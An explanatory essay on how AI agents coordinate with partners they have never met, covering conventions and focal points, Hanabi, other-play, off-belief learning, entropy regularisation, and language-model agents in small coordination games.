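# Do predictable conventions make AI agents better partners for people and other AIs they have not met?

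## What a convention is and what makes a partner predictable

A coordination problem arises when two or more parties can fit their actions together in several ways, and each does well only if the others settle on the same way. Two strangers walking towards each other in a narrow corridor face one. If each steps to their own right, they pass. If each steps to their own left, they pass just as well. If one steps right and the other left, they end up face to face. Write 1 for passing and 0 for blocking each other, with A's payoff first:

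| | B steps right | B steps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A steps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A steps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response, the choice that gives A the best result given what B does, is to step right if B steps right and left if B steps left. So A has to predict what B will do while B is trying to predict what A will do.

AI agents increasingly face problems of this kind. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that driverless cars from different companies share the same roads, and that programming tools have agents built on different companies' language models work on the same code. Such agents may never have practised together. Would they do better with strangers if they acted in regular ways that the strangers could anticipate? And would that regularity make them inflexible, or easy to exploit?

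### Conventions and focal points

In the corridor a rule such as "keep right" removes the difficulty. The standard analysis of such rules comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention in some group if:

1. everyone in the group follows it;
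2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants full conformity, provided that all but one already conform;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have satisfied the same preference had people followed it instead.

All this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

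Keeping right meets these conditions. When everyone else keeps right, stepping left only leads to a collision, so the practice sustains itself. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing its own action alone. Lewis also required that each person prefer that the others conform. A convention is arbitrary because it has an incompatible alternative, in this case keeping left.

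Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition. The objection that matters most for machines is Tyler Burge's, that people can follow a convention without knowing it has alternatives. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because whether it is arbitrary depends on their situation and not on what they believe about it. A trained program is in much the same position, since it may follow a convention without representing any alternative. A less demanding definition is therefore enough for artificial agents. On this definition, a convention is a regular way of acting that solves a coordination problem, works because others expect it, and could have been otherwise.

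Lewis's conditions describe a convention already in force, so strangers meeting for the first time need some other source of expectations. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) influenced Lewis, found one in what he called focal points, options that stand out even though the payoffs don't favour them. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it beforehand. The answer that stood out was noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. He also asked people to write down a positive whole number, with a reward if it matched a partner's. *Focal Points* (Janssen 1998), a review, reports that two-fifths wrote 1, whereas people with no partner to match wrote all sorts of numbers. Partners can settle on 1 because it is the smallest option, even if their favourite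 numbers differ.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden measured the effect in controlled experiments in the 1990s. Janssen reports that two randomly chosen participants who were trying to match gave the same answer with probability 0.80 when naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. People who had nothing to gain from a match gave the same answer far less often. So the participants who were trying to match were looking for an answer the other person would also look for, rather than naming whatever came to mind.

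That works only if both sides see the same labels and have similar backgrounds. Even a seemingly neutral tie-breaker like alphabetical order depends on the language. Hayler and colleagues note that it puts cat before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents reading the same instructions in different languages could follow the same rule and make opposite choices.

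### Consistent, predictable, legible

People use "predictable" to mean several different things. One is consistency, which is a property of a single agent. A consistent agent does the same thing whenever it is in the same situation. In the sense that matters for cooperation, predictability is a relation between an agent and a given partner, who must be able to correctly anticipate the agent's next actions. Imagine a delivery robot that steps right when its internal clock shows an even second and left when it shows an odd one. The robot is consistent, and two such robots with synchronised clocks can predict each other perfectly and pass every time. But a person who meets one in a corridor doesn't know about the clock and guesses its side correctly only about half the time.

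Hayler and colleagues found something similar when they had two language models, both since superseded, play Cat & Dog. In this game, one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, must guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, or remove the wall between them, which lowers the pair's score by 5. A right guess adds 10 to their score and a wrong one subtracts 10. As Alice, Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for cat, which let it cooperate with copies of itself. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "light on" to mean dog. In its reasoning, each model presented its own reading as the natural one. If the two readings match with probability *p*, signalling with the light scores an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Using the light is therefore better only if *p* exceeds three-quarters.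 Strangers with no shared code have little reason to put *p* above a half, so removing the wall is the better choice for them.

Legibility is distinct from predictability. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a motion as predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect that motion, and as legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion, preferably early. For example, when a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand side by side, a straight reach is expected, but for most of its length it fits either cup. An arc that swings out to the left looks odd but reveals the goal almost at once. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

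A movement can be too unusual to be helpful. In a companion study, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) capped how far the robot could stray from the expected path. Exaggerating the motion up to the cap helped novice observers read the robot's goal, but going beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

In the corridor, a stranger who drifts to one side from ten metres away is legible, because the other person can see where the stranger is heading and respond without a rule. A shared convention requires a rule that both people hold. Consistency and predictability achieve little without one. For example, a cleaning cart that always rolls down the middle of the corridor is consistent and predictable, but nobody can get past it.

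### Hanabi, and four ways to meet a partner

Much of the research on cooperating with strangers uses the card game Hanabi because its players rely heavily on conventions. In the two-player game, each person holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Together the players build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, or discards a card to regain a token. A hint names a colour or a number and must point out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the pair loses one of its three lives. Losing the third ends the game, and researchers usually score that as zero. The game also ends shortly after the deck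 runs out.

Suppose the red pile stands at 1 and a player hints "red" about a single card. The rules guarantee only that this card is red. If the partner can see no other red card, it could be any of the nine remaining reds, and only the two 2s would fit, so playing it would fail seven times in nine. A partner using grounded play, which reads actions only for what the rules guarantee, would leave the card alone. But if the two players have agreed that a colour hint on one card means "play this now", the partner plays it and scores. They could equally well have agreed that the hint means "keep this one safe". *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes a community of competitive players that publishes and teaches a whole system of such meanings, including some for hints about a card that the hint does not touch. These are taught conventions,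 which strangers may already share before they first play together. Play can fail when only one partner follows a convention. In a reduced version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues saw language models fail because the receiver of a hint assumed a known human principle, that every hinted card will be played, while the giver did not.

Artificial agents have usually developed their conventions through self-play, in which a program controls both players and improves them together over many games. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where an odd style does no harm. In a cooperative game, it rewards any private code that works between copies. Researchers expose such codes with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with a leading method of the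 time. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the same hint as "play your second". These conventions are arbitrary in the troublesome sense that each formed within a single training run and an outsider has no way to infer it.

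Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner from the first encounter. In the strict sense, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with a training method called other-play, the agents' designers agree only on how to train them, and not even on labels that could serve as focal points. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners of unknown type, as a robot might join an existing football team, and works out during play what they can do and how they do it. In the corridor, the ad hoc player watches the stranger's first half-step and moves accordingly, while the strict zero-shot player arrives with a fixed policy.

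Good cross-play among agents from one method is weak evidence that they will be good partners for others. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call it necessary but not sufficient, since ten runs of the same method can agree on something that no human would think of. They add that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination excludes a common human practice. People who have never practised together often settle a few conventions beforehand, such as who goes in goal in a casual football match. Self-play also doesn't have to produce private codes. In the same study, newer language models were told to write programs that would cooperate with unseen partners. The models had only self-play results to learn from, but their programs still achieved the best cross-play on two games where earlier methods had failed.

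### From correct prediction to good cooperation

The case for making agents predictable is a chain of four links:

1. The partner forms correct expectations of what the agent will do.
2. The partner can act on those expectations.
3. The joint play that results is good.
4. Nobody gains by departing from it.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. The clock-driven robot prevents correct expectations. A Hanabi player may correctly expect the partner to discard a vital card but have no token left for a warning. Accurate expectations that both sides can act on may still lead to a poor outcome, as in the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who go after stag together get 2 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other does. Two players who always hunt hare predict each other without error,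 but each gets half of what they would get by hunting stag together.

A partner can gain by departing from a convention. Suppose two people want the same item, worth 2. If both share, each gets 1. If one shares and the other fights, the fighter gets 2 and the sharer gets 0. If both fight, each gets ½. An agent known always to share gives its partner a reason to fight, which raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 2 and cuts the agent's from 1 to 0. The agent loses because its partner correctly expects it to share.

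This last case is exploitation, in which a partner gains at the agent's expense by anticipating what the agent will do. A rigid agent has a different failing: it keeps to one way of acting when the partner or the situation calls for another, and the joint result suffers. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo driverless taxis that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to give way to the other. Giving way works well when the oncoming driver is a person who simply goes, but between two cars with the same habit it produced a standstill, and neither car gained. The researchers turned the scene into a small game, Narrow Tunnel, in which two agents must swap ends through a gap that fits only one at a time, and both lose a point every turn. The remedy there is for one agent to lead and the other to follow, since the problem arises when both act alike.

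A partner whose payoffs are identical to the agent's has no motive to exploit it, because whatever is better for one is better for the other. Hanabi has this structure, and so does Overcooked, a cooking game in which two cooks share one score. An agent can ruin either game by being too rigid, but it can't be exploited, so a high score in Hanabi is no evidence that its habits are safe with a partner who wants something else. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are the opposite extreme, and Schelling observed that a rational player in them tries to be unpredictable.

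Many everyday dealings fall between these extremes. When a phone call drops, both people want to resume it, but each would rather the other paid for the new call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a payoff of 2 to the person who waits and 1 to the person who calls back, and both get 0 if they both wait or both call. An agent that always calls back solves the problem every time, but it also always pays for the call, and a partner who has noticed the habit has no reason to call first.

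## The lever game and other-play: training without arbitrary conventions

When partners share a single score, neither gains by leaving the other to pay for the call, but they can still fail to settle on the same way of playing. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing what the other does. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. The levers have no numbers or positions that both players could refer to, so each player can only pull one at random. They match one time in ten and earn 0.1 points on average.

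Now suppose one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Two players who each choose among the nine levers that pay 1 will match one time in nine, earning about 0.11 on average. If both pull the odd lever, they earn 0.9 every time, and they can both settle on it because it is the only lever either of them can single out. The odd lever is the better choice for two strangers whenever it pays more than 1/9.

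Self-play never leads agents to choose the lower-scoring lever, because an agent that settles on any of the nine one-point levers scores 1 with its copy. Hu and colleagues trained agents this way from 30 random starting points. The agents scored the full point in training but failed to coordinate when paired with one another.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner's designer has reasoned the same way, though. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the best response to a group of self-play agents is to pull one of the full-reward levers, since none of those agents ever pulls the 0.9 one. In the strict form of zero-shot coordination, designers can count on this shared reasoning because they have agreed on a training method.

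### Symmetries and the two objectives

Other-play turns this reasoning into a training method. It starts from the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of renaming its parts that change nothing of substance. Researchers usually model cooperative games as Dec-POMDPs (decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes). In such a model the game is in some state s, and each player i gets an observation o with probability O and chooses an action. Together the players' actions, written a, earn a shared reward R and move the game to a new state s′ with probability P. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one renaming of states, actions and observations that leaves all of this unchanged:

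- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine full-reward levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not, because that changes the reward. In Hanabi, relabelling the five colours in any of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible ways leaves the game unchanged.

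A policy π is a complete plan of what to do in each situation, and a symmetry turns it into a renamed twin, φ(π). "Always pull lever 4" might become "always pull lever 7". Write J(π¹, π²) for the average score when the first player follows π¹ and the second follows π². The two training objectives then differ by a single symbol, but they rank the levers in opposite orders:

| Method | What training maximises | Value of "always pull lever 4" | Value of "always pull the odd lever" |
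|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | J(π¹, π²) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Other-play | the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ | 1/9 | 0.9 |

Other-play makes a small change to training that can be added to any self-play method. At the start of each game, the program draws a random renaming for each player, who then sees and acts in a renamed copy of the game. In Hanabi, one player's red may be the other's blue. The partner can still understand a hint's literal content, because the cards are renamed along with the hint. But a private code such as "red means discard" fails, because the partner sees the hint as a different colour in four games out of five.

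### Why other-play should be the best shared rule

Hu and colleagues also argued that if all designers are to adopt one learning rule, other-play is the best they can choose. The proof goes as follows:

1. Renaming both players' policies in the same way changes nothing, so J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)).
2. Combining one fixed symmetry with every symmetry in the set gives back the whole set in a different order. A random renaming on top of a fixed one is therefore as random as a fresh draw.
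3. It follows that the other-play value of a policy equals the average score of two players who each draw their own renaming independently and play the policy under it.
4. Where actions and states carry no labels, a learning rule has no means of preferring a policy to its renamed twins, so it must produce each of them equally often. Whatever rule the designers share, their agents will earn the average in step 3 for some policy. Other-play selects the policy for which that average is highest.

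A designer whose counterpart uses other-play then has no reason to switch to anything else, and no other shared rule would work better for the pair. The argument depends on two assumptions that both turned out to matter: step 4's assumption that nothing carries a label, and an unstated assumption that there is only one best policy for other-play to find.

### Hanabi in 2020

The Hanabi test used twelve agents per method, three from each of four network designs, all trained in separate runs. Hu and colleagues added other-play to the base method, whose agents had cooperated badly with one another. They also tried an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or still unknown.

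| Training | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method, auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In Hanabi, unlike in the lever game, agents trained with other-play could drop their private codes and still score almost as well with copies of themselves. The best result came from combining other-play with the auxiliary task, and of the two, the auxiliary task improved cross-play slightly more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging agents to act on what the hints literally establish.

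Random renaming removed opaque colour codes, like the hint that one agent meant as "discard" and its partner took as "play". The researchers also played with an other-play agent themselves. They found that it mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or followed them with a number hint to make the meaning clear. Experienced players don't usually use hints this way, but the researchers found it easy to understand.

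Other-play still allowed conventions that a stranger could not guess. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not disrupt this convention, because it treats all colours alike. This agent was the worst partner for the best other-play agent without the auxiliary task. Agents with the smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but scores dropped as the networks became more complex and different strategies emerged.

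### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot, also trained with the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play bot, knowing nothing about either bot. The order of the bots alternated between participants. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so that an easy deck would not favour either bot.

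People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. This result would be unlikely if the bots were equally good partners (p = 0.004).

The difference is large, but the trial was small, and the researchers called its results preliminary. They let pairs keep their points after losing the last life, where the usual rule gives zero, so both averages are higher than they would be under that rule. The two bots also came from different training set-ups, so the difference can't all be attributed to the renaming. In an earlier study, a hand-written program that another team had designed to play well with people had already averaged about 15 points. The trial measured only scores,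 while later researchers asked whether people could anticipate a bot or liked playing with it.

A high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people. In the trial, people averaged 9.15 with the self-play bot, although it had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained two populations of four agents each. Agents from different populations scored about 20 together, but only because they seldom gave colour hints. The two populations used these hints differently when they did give them, and the researchers found the agents hard to play with.

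### Labels that partners do use

The no-labels assumption suits levers better than it suits people. The people in Schelling's experiments chose to meet under a particular clock, and a method that ignores names would discard whatever makes a place stand out. The assumption also suits language models poorly, because they learn about a game by reading a description of it. Hayler and colleagues tested several models, since superseded, on a new version of the lever game in which one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either lever could have served as a meeting point, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, and most of the others switched between the two.

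Labels helped when they pointed to only one answer. In a small signalling game, players had to pair the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Programs written by the models nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, so they scored almost perfectly with one another. Methods that ignore labels take a safe option in this game and earn less. When the researchers changed the payoffs to make the opposite pairing best, alphabetical order still favoured the original pairing, and scores fell.

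Hayler and colleagues also tested a short text that different developers could all put in their language models' prompts, as an equivalent of a shared learning rule. It told models to avoid any action that relies on a convention they could replace with an equivalent one, which is roughly other-play in plain English. In Cat & Dog, where a player can signal with a light or give up points to remove a wall, models that read the text consistently removed the wall. The text lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made models more likely to choose the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

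### Repeat or switch

The proof's other assumption, that there is only one best policy, fails in a game with just two levers. Treutlein and colleagues let the players pull twice, with 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each player sees the other's first pull before making the second. In the first round, the players choose at random. If their pulls differ, they have learned nothing useful and choose at random again. If their pulls match, they can match again by both repeating that lever or both switching to the other one.

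Each plan earns 0.5 on average, since half the time the players match by luck and then always match again, so other-play rates the two plans equally. But when a player who repeats meets one who switches, every lucky match is followed by a miss, and the average falls to −0.5. In experiments, separate runs of other-play learned the two plans about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw, rather than imperfect training, may explain why the original other-play agents scored over 8 points lower in Hanabi with each other than with themselves. The "play your fifth card" code would fit that explanation.

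Treutlein and colleagues examined the claim that other-play is optimal by formally defining the no-labels setting as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same game with its parts numbered at random and trains a full set of players on it. One player from each designer then plays in the original game, and the score is the average over all the random numberings. They proved that other-play can fall short of the best possible result here, and that adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this. Their rule used a neural network with fixed random weights to assign a number to every course of play. Each designer trained up to 32 policies and kept the one with the highest average number. Separately trained agents then scored close to the theoretical maximum when paired.

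Treutlein and colleagues then argued against their own solution. Two designers who share a random network for breaking ties have indirectly agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. The researchers proposed that designers should be allowed to agree on high-level ideas, such as a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating what worked, but should not share code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

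Adding a third lever removes the problem. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that players who match can repeat their choice, because switching would leave them two levers to choose between. Players who miss can both choose the one lever that neither has tried. Either way, they match in the second round every time. With 1 point for a match and nothing for a miss, the pair averages 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 over the two rounds.

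In other games, removing the arbitrary conventions leaves players with nothing to agree on. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to pick the same card out of five, with colours and positions shuffled separately for each agent. Self-play agents matched perfectly when paired with themselves but only at chance level with others. Other-play agents matched at chance level with everyone, as strangers would if they faced ten identical levers.

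A cue that arose during the game helped them coordinate. Before choosing, each agent could see which card its partner had been attending to a moment earlier, and training rewarded it for attending to the cards its partner would look at next. These agents matched separately trained partners 82% of the time. The cue worked only in combination with other-play, because when the researchers removed other-play from the training, the agents went back to private codes, scoring perfectly among themselves and at chance with others. Benintendi and colleagues tested the cue only between AI agents, which passed each other a direct record of their attention, while people would have to read such a cue from a gaze or a movement.

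### Symmetries that nobody has listed

Other-play also needs someone to list the symmetries beforehand, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder for a kitchen. In Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which one cook may have to infer the recipe from the other's behaviour, Benintendi and colleagues swapped the names of the two ingredients. Each agent sees only part of the kitchen, and when the researchers placed that partial view on a fixed grid of the whole kitchen, agents still developed conventions tied to particular positions. When the researchers centred each view on the agent instead, other-play scored 116.8 in cross-play, compared with the 47 an earlier team reported, so the list of symmetries had probably been incomplete.

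Muglich and colleagues had agents find the symmetries themselves, using a looser definition. An expected return symmetry is a renaming that turns each of the best self-play policies into another that scores equally well, even if the game unfolds differently. The definition also covers policies that sometimes try other actions, so the renaming has to make sense in unusual situations as well. For example, two ways of matching might earn the same total, but one earns it a step later. Swapping them changes the course of the game, so it is a symmetry only under the looser definition, but strangers can still disagree about which to use.

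In Hanabi, each agent first trained six self-play policies. For each of 64 random swaps of actions, it then learned how to rename its observations to maintain the score, and it kept the 11 best results for other-play training. The average cross-play score was 4.02 for ordinary self-play, 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour symmetries, and 21.64 for other-play with the 11 learned ones. Self-play scores barely changed, at 24.04, 23.81 and 23.74 respectively. The learned renamings can probably break some conventions that are unrelated to colour labels and that colour shuffling therefore doesn't affect.

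The approach did much worse in Overcooked V2. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap narrowed mainly because self-play got worse. The two-lever game also remains unsolved, because no renaming of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

### Training agents to keep their options open

A much simpler change to training needs no symmetries at all. Learning programs often get a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made this bonus far larger than usual. One of their examples shows why this might help:

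| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small bonus, each training run commits to action 1 or action 2, and agents from different runs score 0 on average when paired. With a large bonus, neither player can commit. Each faces a partner who picks 1 and 2 equally often, so the gains and losses from those actions cancel out and action 3 becomes the best choice. After training, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, so all of them pick 3 and earn 1.

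Forkel and colleagues proved that in any Dec-POMDP, a large enough bonus makes training end at the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers an idealised form of training with exact, continuous updates and a separate setting for every situation. An earlier version extended it to training in ordinary noisy steps, but the team withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

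Results in Hanabi were better than expected from the theory alone. Increasing the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised two-player cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered self-play scores only from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

Sometimes the necessary bonus is so large that it prevents useful play. In a version of Cat & Dog where revealing the animal loses 8 points and a right guess earns 10, two reliable players would reveal it and finish with 2 points. But in training with a large bonus, the guesser still errs too often for revealing to be worthwhile, so the agents learn to drop out for 1 point. In Yokai, a cooperative game about grouping face-down cards by colour, scores with strangers also matched self-play scores only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn the game.

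Near-perfect agreement within a method also does not carry over to people. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with human proxies, which are models trained on records of human games. Agents trained with a high bonus scored 24.43 with each other, compared with 15.63 for agents trained with an ordinary bonus, but they did no better with the proxies (11.64 compared with 13.60).

### Different code, and different models

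All of these tests ran one team's code many times. Real designers would each write their own, and small choices in code can affect what an agent learns. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such choices matter for other-play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations that differed in details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained eight agents with each. They excluded the half that scored below 5 even in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

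That is encouraging for designers who agree on other-play and write their own code, but the test covered one game and one base training method, and a single team produced all the variants. Other methods, such as off-belief learning, which builds up from grounded play, have not been tested this way. The scores tended to form separate clusters instead of spreading around one average. That would be consistent with several incompatible solutions of the kind Treutlein and colleagues described, which arise as readily within each implementation as between implementations.

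Scores of nearly 5 also leave plenty of room for improvement. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, other-play had reached 4.8 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues report 7.3 for programs written by GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for those by Claude Fable 5.1. In the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, other-play averaged between −11 and 62 with separately trained partners, while programs by four recent language models averaged between 120 and 218. Nobody gave these models a list of symmetries, and programs by different models also worked well together.

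Part of this may come from the models' shared training data, which is the kind of common background that the label-free setting rules out. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the games. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat other-play in all of them. Programs from separate runs also cooperated well in two new kitchens outside the original benchmark.

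## Off-belief learning and the measured size of conventions in Hanabi

One agent trained with other-play, which shuffles Hanabi's colours during training, still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Codes like this form because agents learn to draw conclusions from their partner's choices, and self-play doesn't limit those conclusions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to limit them. An off-belief agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed program, the base policy, had chosen them, but it still expects its partner to cooperate sensibly from then on.

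An agent trained in self-play may take the hint "red" about a single card to mean that the card is playable. An off-belief agent works out which hands would be likely if the base policy had given the hint. A base policy that moves at random gives hints regardless of whether the card is playable, so the agent concludes only that this card is red and the others are not. The first level of off-belief learning produces this kind of play, which is called grounded play.

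### A random past and a cooperative future

Write π₀ for the base policy, π₁ for the policy in training, h for everything a player has seen so far, and s for a possible full state of the game, hidden cards included. The method defines π₁ in three steps:

1. Work out B₀(s | h), the probability of each state s given h if π₀ had made all the moves so far.
2. For each available action a, find the expected score if everyone follows π₁ afterwards: Q(a | h) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) × (score from taking a in s and then following π₁).
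3. Choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T). T is a small positive number, so the best action gets nearly all the probability and equally good actions get equal shares.

Hanabi has too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so the team trained a neural network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's own cards from the game's history. During training, the program draws a hand from this network, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and trains the agent on the resulting score.

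Cat & Dog illustrates why the past and the future need different treatment. If Bob assumes Alice's past moves were random, he learns nothing about the animal from the light, so his best choice is to take the 0.5 points that this version of the game offers for not guessing. Alice can leave for 1 point, but removing the wall still guarantees 5, so she learns to remove it at level 1.

An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, also starts from random play, but it trains the next agent to respond to a partner that keeps moving at random. Such a partner would guess badly even if it could see the animal, so Alice takes her 1 point and leaves. At higher levels, these agents developed private codes using the light without ever finding the option of removing the wall.

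### Why separate runs agree

In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, and when the partner gives it depends on what the receiver will take it to mean. Any code that both sides follow can sustain itself this way. Off-belief learning breaks the circle by fixing the interpretation of past moves before training starts. Hu and colleagues proved that only one policy can then result, working backwards from the end of the game:

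1. At the last move there is no future to consider. The base policy determines what the player believes, so it also determines the value of each action and the probability of choosing it.
2. At the move before, the beliefs again come from the base policy, and step 1 has already settled what will happen next. The choice probabilities are therefore fixed here too.
3. The same argument applies at every earlier move. It reaches the first one because the game has a limited length and no history can repeat.

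Designers who agree on the base policy and on T should therefore get the same agent, without having to list any symmetries. In theory, the players' starting points in training make no difference, but imperfect training can still make separate runs diverge. In Cat & Dog, this began to happen at the higher levels, where small errors in rarely visited situations had built up.

The proof also requires players to take turns. In the corridor, both people step at once and have no earlier actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either side. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other. But if the base policy steps left and right equally often, the second player has no reason to prefer a side, so the first doesn't either. Both then step at random. Separate runs produce the same policy, but the players block each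 other half the time.

Five separately trained level-1 off-belief learning agents averaged 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 with one another. The best self-play agents score over 24, so doing without conventions lowers the score by a little over three points. Much of that loss comes from using hints to identify cards explicitly. Level-1 agents know both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they play. They often run short of hint tokens, and late in the game they gamble by playing cards they know nothing about if they have lives to spare.

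### How conventions return at higher levels

Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 as the base policy, level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. A level-1 partner is helpful, so its choices carry information that a random partner's would not. If a level-1 partner passes up a move that looks good, a level-2 agent can infer that the partner probably saw a reason not to make it.

Hu and colleagues traced the agents' hint conventions to a habit of this kind. To get its partner to play a card, the level 1 agent names either the colour or the number first, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card that is safe to play. The level 2 agent learns to treat the order as a signal. Later levels strengthen the signal and add finer distinctions.

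Anyone who runs the procedure should arrive at the same conventions, so they are not arbitrary in the way self-play codes are, but a partner who has not run it still has to guess them. The researchers tested this with two outside partners. One was itself an other-play agent and signals playable cards mainly by number. The other signals them mainly by colour, because the researchers rewarded colour hints early in its training.

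| Agent | With itself | With a separate run | With the number-hinting partner | With the colour-hinting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

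The first level above grounded play raised the off-belief agents' scores with every partner. At higher levels, their scores kept rising with the colour-hinting partner but slipped with the number-hinting one. Other-play and off-belief learning both aim to exclude arbitrary conventions, yet their agents use hints differently enough to lose about nine points when paired. The level 4 off-belief agents were still much more versatile than the other-play agents, and they scored higher with a model trained on human games (16.76 against 8.55).

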